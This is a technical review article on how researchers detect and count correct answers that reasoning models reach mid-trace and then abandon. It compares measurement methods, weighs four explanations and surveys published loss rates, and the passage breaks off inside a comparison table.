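# Correct answers that reasoning models reach and then abandon

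## Reasoning traces and the ways to read an answer before the end

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace resembles scratch paper, with partial sums, false starts, an answer, a check of that answer, and sometimes a different answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made this type of model familiar.

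Some traces reach the right answer but end in a wrong one. Others never state the right answer but would have produced it if the model had been stopped earlier and made to answer. How common such losses are, and what they show about the model, depends on how one reads an answer from an unfinished trace. Researchers use four methods: searching the text for answers, interrupting the model and making it answer, letting it continue many times from the same point, and applying a small classifier to its internal activations. These methods measure different things and can disagree about the same trace. All of them need the full trace, and the classifier also needs the activations. Closed models expose neither, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

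### Why a trace holds several answers

Long traces come from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training raises the probability of the attempts that earn a reward. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, describe a reward with two parts. One part is for format, which requires the model to enclose its working between opening and closing markers. The other is for a correct final response, which in mathematics a program can check against a key. A reward of this kind does not grade the working between the markers. A model that reaches the right answer, questions it, tries another route and returns to it therefore earns as much as one that stops at once, while a model that replaces a wrong answer with a right one gains the reward for correctness. Rechecking can thus increase the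 reward, and the model is not penalised for the added length.

Other models learn to write reasoning traces by distillation, in which a developer has a strong reasoning model write traces for many problems and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce them. Of the models that recur in this literature, *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) classes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1 as trained by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B as trained by distillation.

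Either way, the model tends to go on after its first answer. It substitutes the result back into the problem, rereads the question or solves it by a second method, and each such check can end in another answer to the same question. The part of the trace after the first answer is the reflection. (Kang and colleagues also use the word for the shorter stretch between two successive answers.)

### Stated answers

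A stated answer is one that the model itself writes in the trace. Searching for the word "answer" is not enough to find these answers, because a contest problem may ask for a remainder or for the sum of a numerator and a denominator, and the trace contains many other numbers.

Kang and colleagues use a second language model to find answers in a trace. Given the problem and the trace with its lines numbered, the model first identifies which quantity the problem asks for and in what form. It then records each line that states this quantity or leaves only a trivial step to reach it, such as reducing a fraction. It skips intermediate results and does not judge correctness; a separate program compares each recorded answer with the key. Human annotators checked the 426 answers the model had marked in 100 traces and accepted about 94% of them.

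Puzzles allow a stricter check. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes extracting intermediate solutions from traces and testing them in a simulator of the puzzle. For multiple-choice questions, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, have a second language model read the trace up to a given step and name the option the trace has settled on, or return "N/A". Allowing "N/A" gives the second model less reason to solve the question itself.

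This method finds only answers that the model wrote down, so it misses a result that the working implies but no line states. It can also count tentative answers, such as "So the answer is 5?", which qualifies under the rules of Kang and colleagues.

### Forced answers

A prefix is a trace cut off at some point before its end, and a forced answer is what the model gives when it must answer from a prefix at once. The procedure is short:

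1. Cut the trace at the chosen point.
2. Append the marker that closes the trace, usually with a few words that lead into an answer.
3. Let the model complete the answer, and compare it with the key.

The procedure leaves the original trace unchanged, so one can repeat it at any number of points. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, do so every 512 tokens and allow at most 48 tokens for the answer. Ballon and colleagues cut at each tenth of the trace, starting with an empty trace. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, force an answer after every sentence, which gives a sequence of answers. Because the answer can flip briefly, say from option C to B and back, they also compute a smoothed sequence, in which a new answer counts only once it has held for a set number of steps.

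On multiple-choice questions, the method gives the probabilities of A, B, C and D as well as a single letter, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ballon and colleagues also record how much probability goes to tokens that are not options, which helps detect when the model was not about to answer in the expected form.

The weakness of a forced answer is that the model did not give it on its own. Without the interruption, it might have written three more pages before answering, and the interruption may come halfway through a calculation. The wording of the interruption could also matter. For the Qwen3 models, Ballon and colleagues add a sentence about limited time before the closing marker, and they repeat the measurement with the marker alone to see whether the sentence makes a difference.

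*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) compares each forced answer with the one the model gives after its full trace, not with the answer key. This comparison shows when the model settles on an answer, but not whether that answer is correct, so it can't show whether the model abandoned a correct one.

### Rollouts from a prefix

A rollout is one sampled continuation of a question or prefix, run to a final answer. The model continues from the prefix without being told to stop. Because each token is drawn at random from the model's probabilities, repeated rollouts from the same prefix can end in different answers. The share of rollouts that end in each answer estimates how likely the model is to reach that answer from that prefix.

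*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) takes a prefix every 16 tokens and samples 16 rollouts from each, so a 600-token trace requires more than 600 extra continuations. Even then, the estimate at each prefix is rough. If the true chance of a right answer is one half, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 rollouts and 25 with four. Some uses require less sampling. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) restarts the model once at each boundary between lines of thought. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each trace at a fixed fraction of its length and treats an answer as more reliable if the model reaches it again after regenerating the rest.

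Rollouts measure the answer a trace will eventually reach, which may differ from the answer it would give if forced to answer now. Zhou and colleagues call the chance that the forced answer is correct the commitment, and the chance that the eventual answer is correct the verdict. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping now would help the first trace and hurt the second, but rollouts alone would give 50% for both. If π is the commitment and Φ is the verdict at some point, the expected accuracy gained by stopping there is π − Φ.

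Another reason rollouts alone are not enough is that the chance of ending correctly already averages over everything the model might write next. If that chance is 50%, the next step may move it to 70% or 30%, but the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, must average 50%. Such a quantity is called a martingale. Its average over an unselected set of traces therefore stays level even where further reasoning regularly spoils good answers. This damage shows only when rollouts are compared with forced answers.

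### Probes on hidden states

A language model computes a long vector of numbers, called its hidden state or activations, at every token in every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these vectors. Researchers build one by saving the hidden states at many points in many traces, labeling each point, fitting the classifier, and testing it on traces that were not used to fit it. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one token. An attention probe, the kind that Boppana and colleagues use, also learns how much weight to give each token in the prefix and pools their hidden states.

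What a probe measures depends on its labels. Boppana and colleagues train theirs to predict which option the model will finally choose, right or wrong. Scalena and colleagues label each sentence by its forced answer. They set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no trace and its confidence with the full trace; if those are 0.3 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.6. They label a sentence "no-guess" if the model's confidence is below the threshold. If it is above, they label the sentence "final-guess" when the forced answer matches the model's eventual answer and "mid-guess" when it does not. A probe can also be trained to predict whether the answer available now is correct, or whether the final answer will be. Predicting whether the final answer will be correct estimates the same quantity as rollouts, with a small fraction of the compute.

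A successful probe shows that the hidden states carry the information. It does not show that the model uses it.

Two measures of a score's quality recur, AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated probe scores 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score from that probe would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the answers now scored at 0.4 would still be correct about 80% of the time. A rule that stops a trace when the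 score passes 0.9 therefore needs a calibrated score if 0.9 is supposed to mean a 90% chance that the answer is correct.

### One trace read four ways

An answer is lost when an earlier reading of the trace gives the right answer but the final answer is wrong. A gained answer is the reverse. If the right answer is 41, a change from 41 to 47 is a loss and a change from 53 to 41 is a gain. Comparing earlier and final accuracy shows only the number of gains minus the number of losses. If forced answers at some checkpoint are right on 60 questions out of 100 and final answers are right on 70, there may be 10 gains and no losses, or 15 gains and 5 losses.

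Studies differ in where they read the earlier answer. Ballon and colleagues compare the answer before any reasoning with the answer after all of it. Zhou and colleagues count a trace if any forced answer in its first 2,048 tokens was right and the final answer was wrong. Kang and colleagues label each change from a correct stated answer to an incorrect one, which a later change may still reverse. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues distinguish two cases in rollouts: an "escape", where the right answer leads at the start but not at the end, and a "failed rescue", where it takes the lead only partway through and then loses it.

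The method used to read an answer before the end can greatly affect the result, as an invented example shows. A model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, including six multiples of both, so the correct answer is 27 + 14 = 41. The model ends with 47, which counts the six shared multiples once instead of leaving them out. The probe in the table estimates the chance that the answer available at the point being read is correct.

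| Checkpoint | What the trace has reached | Latest stated answer | Forced answer | Rollouts ending in 41 / 47, of 16 | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5 | none | 53 | 7 / 8 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Removes the six shared multiples from each group, leaving 27 and 14; then recalls the textbook formula for "3 or 5" | none | 41 | 6 / 10 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Writes 33 + 20 − 6 without working it out | none | 47 | 2 / 14 | 0.30 |
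| 4 | Writes "the total is 47" | 47 | 47 | 1 / 15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Repeats the sum and closes the trace | 47 | 47 | 0 / 16 | 0.08 |

The forced answers show a lost answer, because the model would have given 41 at checkpoint 2. The stated answers show none, because the text states only 47. The rollouts also show none if each checkpoint is read by its most common final answer, which is 47 throughout. By checkpoint 2 the text has already turned towards the wrong formula, and most continuations follow it. The probe agrees with the forced answers, but only because of its labels. A perfect probe for the correctness of the final answer would score checkpoint 2 at about 6/16, or 0.375, so a threshold of 0.5 would show no loss.

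Small changes to the trace or the method can change whether an answer counts as lost. If the trace had one more line at checkpoint 2, "27 + 14 = 41", the stated answers would also show a lost answer. The forced answers would not show one if the only checkpoints were 1, 3 and 5, or if smoothing required an answer to hold for two checkpoints. The steady fall in the rollouts is consistent with the rule that the verdict has no predictable trend, because this trace was chosen for ending in a wrong answer.

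The gap between forced answers and rollouts also shows how much stopping early would change expected accuracy. If we treat each forced answer as certain, stopping at checkpoint 2 raises expected accuracy by 1 − 0.375, or about 63 percentage points. Stopping at checkpoint 1, where the forced answer is 53 and seven of 16 rollouts still reach 41, lowers it by about 44 points.

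## Four accounts of what an abandoned correct answer shows

Suppose a researcher interrupts a model partway through its trace and forces an answer. The model gives 41, which is right, but its final answer is 47. The model may have had good internal evidence for 41 and carried on anyway. It may have been wavering among several numbers and happened to give 41 when interrupted. It may have leaned towards 47 since before the trace began. Or it may have run a kind of check that usually helps but this time led it to the wrong answer. What else we should expect to find in the same models depends on which explanation is right.

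Some correct answers are lost only because the trace ran out of room, so none of the four accounts is needed to explain them. *Settle* (2026) applies a retrospective rule to traces from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The rule stops each trace at the first point from which every later forced answer is correct. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it raised accuracy from 85.6% to 94.4%. With twice that limit, it raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 95.4%. Most of the apparent loss at the shorter limit therefore seems to come from traces that had reached the correct answer but were cut off before they finished.

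### Unused knowledge

On this account, a model that reaches the right answer also has information that the answer is right but fails to act on it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that reasoning models "encode a notion of correctness yet fail to exploit it". In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) partly attribute wrong answers to an "inability to stop at the right time".

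This argument depends on the difference between solving a problem and deciding that one has solved it. Rewarding correct final answers trains the first skill directly but does little to train the second, because the reward doesn't penalize extra length. A model could therefore develop a good internal check on its answers that never controls when it stops. Zhang and colleagues support this account with a probe that estimates whether an intermediate answer is correct. They observe that models keep writing after the probe's score is already high.

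Caldarella and colleagues add an argument against luck. They found losses on 24% of the solved free-form questions and 11% of the solved multiple-choice ones. If losses were random fluctuations, they should be at least as common on multiple-choice questions, where a random answer is often right.

When a model keeps writing after a correct answer and still ends with it, this shows only wasted effort. When the model replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, the unused-knowledge account requires the internal signal to be higher at the correct answer than at the wrong one in the same trace. A rule that uses this signal to decide when to stop, without an answer key, should then produce more correct final answers than letting the traces run to the end. The other accounts give no reason to expect that increase. The stopping rule of Zhang and colleagues cut tokens by 19% and left accuracy unchanged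 at 88.6%, which fits wasted effort better than unused knowledge.

### Chance hits

A model that wavers among candidates will sometimes pass through the right one, and frequent interruptions will catch it there. Take the extreme case, in which every reading is an independent guess with probability p of being right. With k readings before the final answer, the chance that at least one is right and the final answer is wrong is

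(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^k].

For guesses among four options, p is 0.25. With three early readings, a lost answer appears 43% of the time, and with nine, 69% of the time. These figures overstate the effect because readings of a real trace share most of their text and so are far from independent. But a model with no knowledge can still produce lost answers, and more of them appear as the number of readings increases.

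Datta and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models' forced answers flipped briefly about three times per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions, and they treat these flips as noise. Counting a trace as lost because of a single correct reading therefore counts some of that noise as loss. Oracle stopping, which uses the answer key to end a trace at its first correct prefix, also counts answers that are correct by luck. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an oracle that chose among fixed token budgets helped R1-Qwen3-8B most on two factuality benchmarks, raising accuracy from 54% to 73%. One of these benchmarks has only two possible answers.

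Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, show how chance could produce a rise in accuracy followed by a fall. They picture answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with centre m and spread s, and the reward is another bell curve with centre c and width w. The expected reward is then proportional to

(w² + s²)^(−1/2) × exp(−(c − m)² / (2(w² + s²))).

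If the model's centre is far from the rewarded region, widening the spread at first brings more answers into that region. Past a certain point, it scatters answers too widely and the reward falls. The reward is highest when w² + s² equals (c − m)², so with w = 1 and the centres 3 apart, the best spread is about 2.8. The centre m stays fixed throughout, so the model's reasoning doesn't improve. If longer thinking mainly widens the spread, then the model both reaches and abandons a right answer in the middle of a trace through random variation.

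To test this, Ghosal and colleagues replaced the marker that closes the trace with the word "Wait" each time a model produced it. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as traces lengthened to about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The spread of sampled answers also grew with trace length in the one model they checked. The experiment is limited because a model that is forced to continue is in a different situation from one that continues on its own.

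Defenders of chance can also argue that the comparison between free-form and multiple-choice questions overlooks how many candidates the model is choosing between, which determines the rate of lucky hits and can be far fewer than the answers a question permits. If the correct answer is 41 or 47 and the model is guessing between them, it is right half the time, even though the question allows any whole number. The free-form questions may also have been harder.

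Counting abandoned correct answers using only the answer key cannot separate the two accounts. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) uses GPT-5 to sort wrong traces by type of error. GPT-5 is instructed to choose "overthinking" whenever the correct answer appears anywhere in the trace but isn't the final answer, so a passing guess gets the same label as a finished derivation.

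A better comparison uses the wrong options as a control. When a model ends on a wrong option out of four, one of the remaining three is right. If the model only reaches the right option along the way by luck, it should reach each of the other two about as often, provided all three look equally plausible. If it has knowledge that it fails to use, the right option should turn up more often. Pure wavering also implies that the model gains correct answers about as often as it loses them, because nothing pushes it in either direction.

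Repeating the run gives limited evidence about what a lost answer shows. In *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 46.8% of the questions that had shown a lost answer showed one again when the model started afresh. But the model may guess each time it is given a hard question, as the post notes. A commenter suggested keeping the trace up to the correct reading and sampling new continuations from there. The reply was that a lucky guess would also tend to disappear in those continuations.

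Nguyen and colleagues tested whether one kind of chance, the sampling noise in measuring accuracy, could explain the drops. They sampled eight answers at each of several random points in a trace and fitted the best sequence of accuracies that never falls. They report that the observed drops can be larger than sampling noise around that sequence would produce. The model's chance of answering correctly can therefore fall as the trace goes on, so sampling noise isn't the full explanation. However, a model that wavers as its text changes would also show such falls.

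### An answer settled before the trace

On this account, the model has largely settled on its answer before it writes anything, and it uses the trace to justify that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call this post-hoc reasoning and explain why a good reasoner might do it. Computation is limited, and rederiving a belief the model already holds with high confidence is a poor use of it. A confident model should therefore write less. It should also discount reasoning that contradicts its first belief, because a mistake in a long derivation may be more likely than an error in the belief. But if the first belief is wrong, the model will discount a correct derivation.

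On this account, a model loses a correct answer when it starts with a wrong one, works its way to the right one and then goes back. *TuringSpace* (2026), a study of models that solve interactive visual puzzles, describes traces in which the model reasons out the correct solution and then returns to its first, wrong belief. The model switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of the attempts, and in almost all of those it noticed its error only once the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

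If answers are settled in advance, changes of mind should be rare. Datta and colleagues found that forced answers changed in only 32% of queries to Qwen3-4B. That average includes tasks in which the model only picks a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, about half the traces contained a change. In mathematics, Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of the stretches between successive stated answers left the answer unchanged or replaced it with an equally correct one. This is weaker support than it seems, because the first stated answer comes after the main derivation. Only 17% to 48% of the tokens came after that answer in the eight models they studied, so the answer may well have been open for most of the trace.

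An early answer would also match the final one on easy questions, which a model can answer at once and then confirm. Errors are more telling. If a wrong answer was settled beforehand, a reading taken before the trace should already give it, and a trace that reaches the right answer and then loses it should tend to return to that wrong answer. Neither wavering nor a check that misfires gives a reason to return to the first answer in particular. The evidence from Cox and colleagues is also limited because they worked mainly with models that had no reinforcement learning for long reasoning. In the one reasoning model they tried, they could partly predict the final answer in advance but could rarely change it by altering the hidden states they had used for the prediction.

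### The cost of checking

Any check that catches errors will sometimes flag a right answer as wrong. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of right answers that checking overturns, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Checking then repairs (1 − a)r of all answers and spoils af, so it improves accuracy when (1 − a)r is larger than af. Suppose f is 2% and r is 20%. If 70 of 100 first answers are right, checking repairs 6 and spoils 1.4 on average. If 95 are right, it repairs 1 and spoils 1.9. At these rates, checking improves accuracy only when fewer than about 91% of first answers are right.

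On this account, models have a useful habit of rechecking their answers, and they sometimes wrongly reject a correct one. Rewarding correct final answers will preserve this habit as long as it fixes more answers than it spoils, so the losses need no further explanation. Kang and colleagues provide the main support. Across their eight models, the text after the first stated answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. When they had Qwen3-8B stop as soon as a detector found a first answer, its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Even on MATH-500, one of the easier sets, it fell by 3.0 points.

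Unlike the others, this account predicts that checking gains more correct answers than it loses, so removing the checks lowers accuracy. If the rates of gain and loss stay roughly constant, losses should also outnumber gains where first answers are nearly always right.

Kang and colleagues also found that models stated more answers per trace on easy problems than on hard ones. This fits the account less well, because it means that the models checked most where there was least to repair. A net gain also does not show that the losses were unavoidable. A model that could tell a false alarm from a real error would keep the repairs and avoid most of the losses, but the arithmetic does not establish whether reasoning models could do that.

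### Probability, self-assessment and knowledge

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that the right answer had high probability, that the model could tell it was right, and that the model knew it.

When a model is forced to answer, it may barely prefer the option it ranks highest. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that, before writing any reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the correct option a probability of 0.285 and a wrong one 0.268. By a quarter of the way through the trace, the wrong option was ahead, and it stayed there. Anyone who looks only at the top option will count this as a lost correct answer, even though the correct option initially led by only 0.017.

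Even a large probability may reflect only the most recent text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took worked solutions with correct steps and replaced only the final sentence with one that stated a wrong answer. Accuracy dropped from 97% to 28%, and the model gave the stated wrong answer in 63% of trials. Likewise, a model forced to answer right after writing "so maybe 41" could answer 41 because it has just written that number.

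We can say that a model could tell it was right only if some signal separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers can look for such a signal by asking the model or by training a probe on its hidden states. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes an example of the first method, earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues in which a model proposes several candidate answers and then predicts whether each is correct.

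Either signal can look better than it is if it depends only on the question and not on the answer. If a model got 95% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, with equal numbers of each, a score that detected only whether a question was easy would reach an AUROC of about 0.85. That score couldn't help choose between 41 and 47 in a single trace, since both answer the same question. The relevant test therefore compares right and wrong answers to the same question.

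Knowledge requires still more. In ordinary use, someone who guesses correctly does not know, however sure they feel. It is reasonable to say that a model knows an answer only if it is right for reasons that would keep it right. What the model has worked out should support the answer, and the answer should stay the same when the question is reworded or the response is resampled. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, found that in 3% of the cases they examined, stopping early gave a correct answer that the shortened trace did not logically support. Those answers may have been guesses, but they may also rest on computation that the model did not write out, so a lack of support in the text does not prove that the model didn't know the answer.

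The invented trace from the previous section shows how the claims differ. At its second checkpoint the forced answer was 41, which is a matter of probability. The probe scored that answer 0.71 and later scored 47 at 0.15, which would be evidence that the model could tell them apart. The answer also had support, because the trace had already counted 27 and 14, which add up to 41. Whether the model knew that the answer was 41 depends on whether knowledge must also guide what one does next, since only six of the 16 continuations ended in 41. The unused-knowledge account requires only that a signal separates right from wrong answers within a question and that the model ignores it, so it can leave that point open.

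### Which accounts can hold together

Unused knowledge and chance are competing explanations for a single lost answer, because a lucky guess gives the model no information about whether the answer is correct. Across many traces, both can occur, with the model guessing on questions beyond its ability and abandoning answers it knew on questions within it. The overall rate of lost answers then depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

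The view that abandoned correct answers are a side effect of checking is about averages, so it is compatible with any explanation of a single case. If there was a strong signal that the overturned answers were correct, checking still helps on average but wastes knowledge. Little was lost by discarding them if they were guesses.

An answer settled beforehand can also occur together with unused knowledge, when the model derives the right answer, registers that it is right and still returns to its first answer. A settled answer is harder to reconcile with chance, since a settled model should not waver. The two are compatible if only the forced answers waver, and Datta and colleagues treat brief flips around a stable answer this way.

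The table gives each account in its pure form, as if it explained every lost answer.

| | Unused knowledge | Chance hits | Settled beforehand | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Traces pass through the right answer more often than through equally plausible wrong ones | Losses rise with the number of readings; gains and losses are about equal | Few changes of any kind; losses are mostly returns to a wrong first answer | Gains outnumber losses, except where first answers are nearly always right |
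| Repeatability | Repeated forced answers from the same prefix agree on the right answer, and rewording the question does not remove it | Losses recur only as often as the model's spread of answers to that question implies | The same wrong final answer recurs in new runs | Many questions with a lost answer come out right in a new run |
| Hidden states | A correctness signal is higher at the lost answer than at the wrong answer that replaces it | No signal separates right from wrong answers to the same question | The final answer is readable before the trace, even when it is wrong | Overturned right answers look doubtful, much like wrong ones |
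| Early exit | Stopping on the signal gives higher accuracy than the full trace | Only oracle stopping gains accuracy | Stopping early saves tokens and hardly changes accuracy | Stopping at the first answer lowers accuracy |
| Training | Teaching the model to stop on its own signal recovers lost answers | Losses shrink only as the model gets better at the questions | Accuracy improves through better answers before the trace | Training away the checks lowers accuracy, most of all on hard questions |

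## How often correct answers are lost

Published rates of lost answers run from about 2% of traces to 33% of questions. Occasional losses are easy to explain as a side effect of useful checking, but a loss on one question in three is much harder to explain that way. The studies differ in their models, tasks and methods of counting. Kang and colleagues use stated answers, Ballon and colleagues compare forced answers before and after the trace, and Caldarella and colleagues force an answer after every line.

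### Gains, losses and net accuracy

Take two readings of the same traces, an earlier one and the final one. Each trace is right both times, wrong both times, gained or lost. Early accuracy is the share that is right both times plus the share lost. Final accuracy is the share that is right both times plus the share gained. Subtracting one from the other gives

final accuracy = early accuracy + gained − lost.

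If accuracy falls by 5 percentage points between the readings, at least 5% of the traces must have lost a correct answer. If accuracy rises, some traces may still have lost one, but the rise alone doesn't show whether any did.

Ballon and colleagues report both sides. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 and two of gpt-oss on two benchmarks, with three runs each. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions across 14 subjects with ten options each.

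On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 30.8–42.3% without a reasoning trace to 49.0–73.1% with one, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 40.4–50.4% to 61.1–79.4%. The models lost 7–11% of the questions on GPQA Diamond and 4–5% on MMLU-Pro, answering them correctly without a trace but incorrectly with one. Every model's accuracy rose by at least 18.1 points on both benchmarks. Since the rise equals the share of questions gained minus the share lost, each model gained at least 25% of the questions on GPQA Diamond and 22% on MMLU-Pro. For every answer lost, the models gained at least two and a half on GPQA Diamond and more than four on MMLU-Pro.

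Some of these losses came from formatting rather than reasoning. The instructions asked for a single letter, but in 27% of its traces Qwen3-8B put its answer in a LaTeX box, a formatting command common in mathematics. This pushed the answer read at the end of the trace towards option A, so the model's accuracy dropped between the 90% point of the trace and the end. If the model had the right answer without reasoning and the formatting turned it into "A", it was counted as a loss even though no step in the trace overturned the answer.

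Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. They sampled 60 problems from two years of the AIME, a hard American high-school contest, 32 times each, so these problems account for 56% of the traces. Over 90% of the reflections between one stated answer and the next confirmed the earlier answer. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. The remaining reflections replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one or a right answer with a wrong one.

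Their accuracy figures limit how often a right answer can have given way to a wrong one. Each correction within a trace adds one right answer and each reversal removes one, so accuracy rises only if corrections outnumber reversals, provided that the final answer matches the last stated one. Accuracy rose from the first stated answer to the final one in all eight models, whether benchmarks are weighted equally or by number of traces. Corrections therefore outnumbered reversals, and for most models fewer than 2% of reflections replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

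We estimate that at most about 5% of Qwen3-8B's traces stated the right answer and still ended wrong, assuming that 2% of its reflections were corrections. If fewer were, the limit is lower. The traces contained about five stated answers on average, and therefore four reflections, which gives 8 corrections per 100 traces. Accuracy over all 3,427 traces rose by 3.3 points, so there were 8 − 3.3, or about 5, reversals per 100 traces. The 5% is an upper limit because some of the traces with reversals later returned to the right answer.

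The averages conceal a few cases in which losses exceeded gains. There are 40 pairs of model and benchmark, and accuracy fell between the first and final answer in three of them:

- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 53.3% to 52.1% on AIME 2024, so at least 12 of its 960 traces lost a correct first answer.
- DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B fell from 92.8% to 90.7% on AMC, an easier contest.
- DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 96.4% to 95.8% on AMC.

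The average gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points is also somewhat uncertain. On MATH-500, about 24 of DeepSeek-R1-0528's 500 first answers were wrong but only 8 of its final answers were, so it must have corrected at least two-thirds of its wrong first answers. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, although about 10% of its first answers were wrong. This difference may arise because errors on easier problems are slips that a quick check catches. Misread answers could also explain it. About 6% of the extracted answers failed the human check, and if the method misreads a correct first answer, the model appears to have fixed a mistake. AIME answers are whole numbers, which leaves less room for misreading than the expressions and intervals in MATH-500. The true benefit of reflection could therefore be smaller than the measured gain.

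### Losses at any point and the oracle

Caldarella and colleagues cut each trace at its line breaks and force an answer from every prefix, including the empty one. They do this by appending the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box. A separate language model then extracts the answer. They count a question as lost if any prefix gave the right answer but the full trace did not, and they calculate the share of all questions that were lost.

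With this method, Qwen3 lost the correct answer on 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of AIME 2025 questions. InternS1, another open-weight model, lost it on 20.3% and 33.3%. The rates varied more for five models that reason about images. DualMind-VLM, trained to choose between fast and slow reasoning, lost the correct answer on 3.9% of questions in AI2D, a set about diagrams. R1-VL lost it on 23.3% of questions in MathVision, a harder set of visual mathematics problems.

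Caldarella and colleagues also report what would happen under oracle stopping. If each trace had ended at its first correct prefix, Qwen3's accuracy would have been 77.9% on GPQA instead of 55.8%, and 91.7% on AIME 2025 instead of 58.3%. This may look like a second finding that supports the first, but it follows from the definition of a loss. The oracle is right on a question whenever at least one prefix gives the right answer. The full trace counts as a prefix, so on each of these questions the model either ended with the right answer or lost it. Therefore

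oracle accuracy = final accuracy + loss rate.

On GPQA, Qwen3 has an accuracy of 55.8% and a loss rate of 22.1%, which add up to the oracle's accuracy of 77.9%. For InternS1, an accuracy of 64.4% and a loss rate of 20.3% add up to 84.7%. Because the oracle's gain always equals the loss rate, we can't use it to tell whether a model knew the answers it lost or reached them by luck.

The same identity explains why the oracle in Zhou and colleagues' study improved accuracy so little. It raised accuracy by 1.8 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 2.5 points for one with 7 billion. The evaluation sets had 110 and 80 traces, so each gain comes from two traces. The 95% intervals are 0 to 4.5 points for the smaller model and 0 to 6.2 points for the larger one.

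The AIME 2025 results of Caldarella and colleagues should be treated with caution. If each model produced one trace per problem, the published percentages can't cover all 30 problems in the contest, since 91.7% of 30 is 27.5. Qwen3's four figures (25.0% with no trace, 58.3% with the full trace, 91.7% with the oracle and 33.3% lost) fit 12 or 24 problems, and InternS1's (11.1%, 38.9%, 72.2% and 33.3%) fit 18. The GPQA percentages don't fit the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond either.

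These fractions may arise because the counts leave out some traces, such as those that hit a length limit. Averaging over several runs could also produce them, but the same number of runs would have to fit both models. If the totals were 12 and 18, the loss rate of 33.3% would mean four problems for Qwen3 and six for InternS1. The 95% confidence interval for four out of 12 is about 14% to 61%, and even for eight out of 24 it is about 18% to 53%. The AIME results show that such losses occur, but they don't establish that a third is the typical rate. The GPQA rates of 20.3% and 22.1% are close to each other and are probably based on many more questions.

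Caldarella and colleagues also plot how likely the image models are to remain correct after first reaching the right answer. The probability falls to about 0.2 after roughly 100 further steps, but the models lose far fewer than 80% of the right answers they reach. In the averaged results without early stopping, the models ended with the right answer on 66.5% of questions and lost it on 10.1%, so 87% of the traces that ever reached the right answer also ended with it. The average trace had only 17 steps, so very few can have continued for 100 steps after a right answer, and the model was probably struggling in those few.

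### Why the counts differ

In a fourth count, Zhou and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B eight times on each of 367 problems from MATH-500, the most runs per problem of the counts outside AIME. Of the 2,936 traces, 100 (3.4%) lost an early correct answer. The rate was 1.9% for Qwen3.5-2B and 3.8% for the DeepSeek model on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Study | Earlier reading | Tasks | Lost | As a share of |
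|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Each stated answer | Five mathematics benchmarks | Under 2% in most models (derived above) | Reflections |
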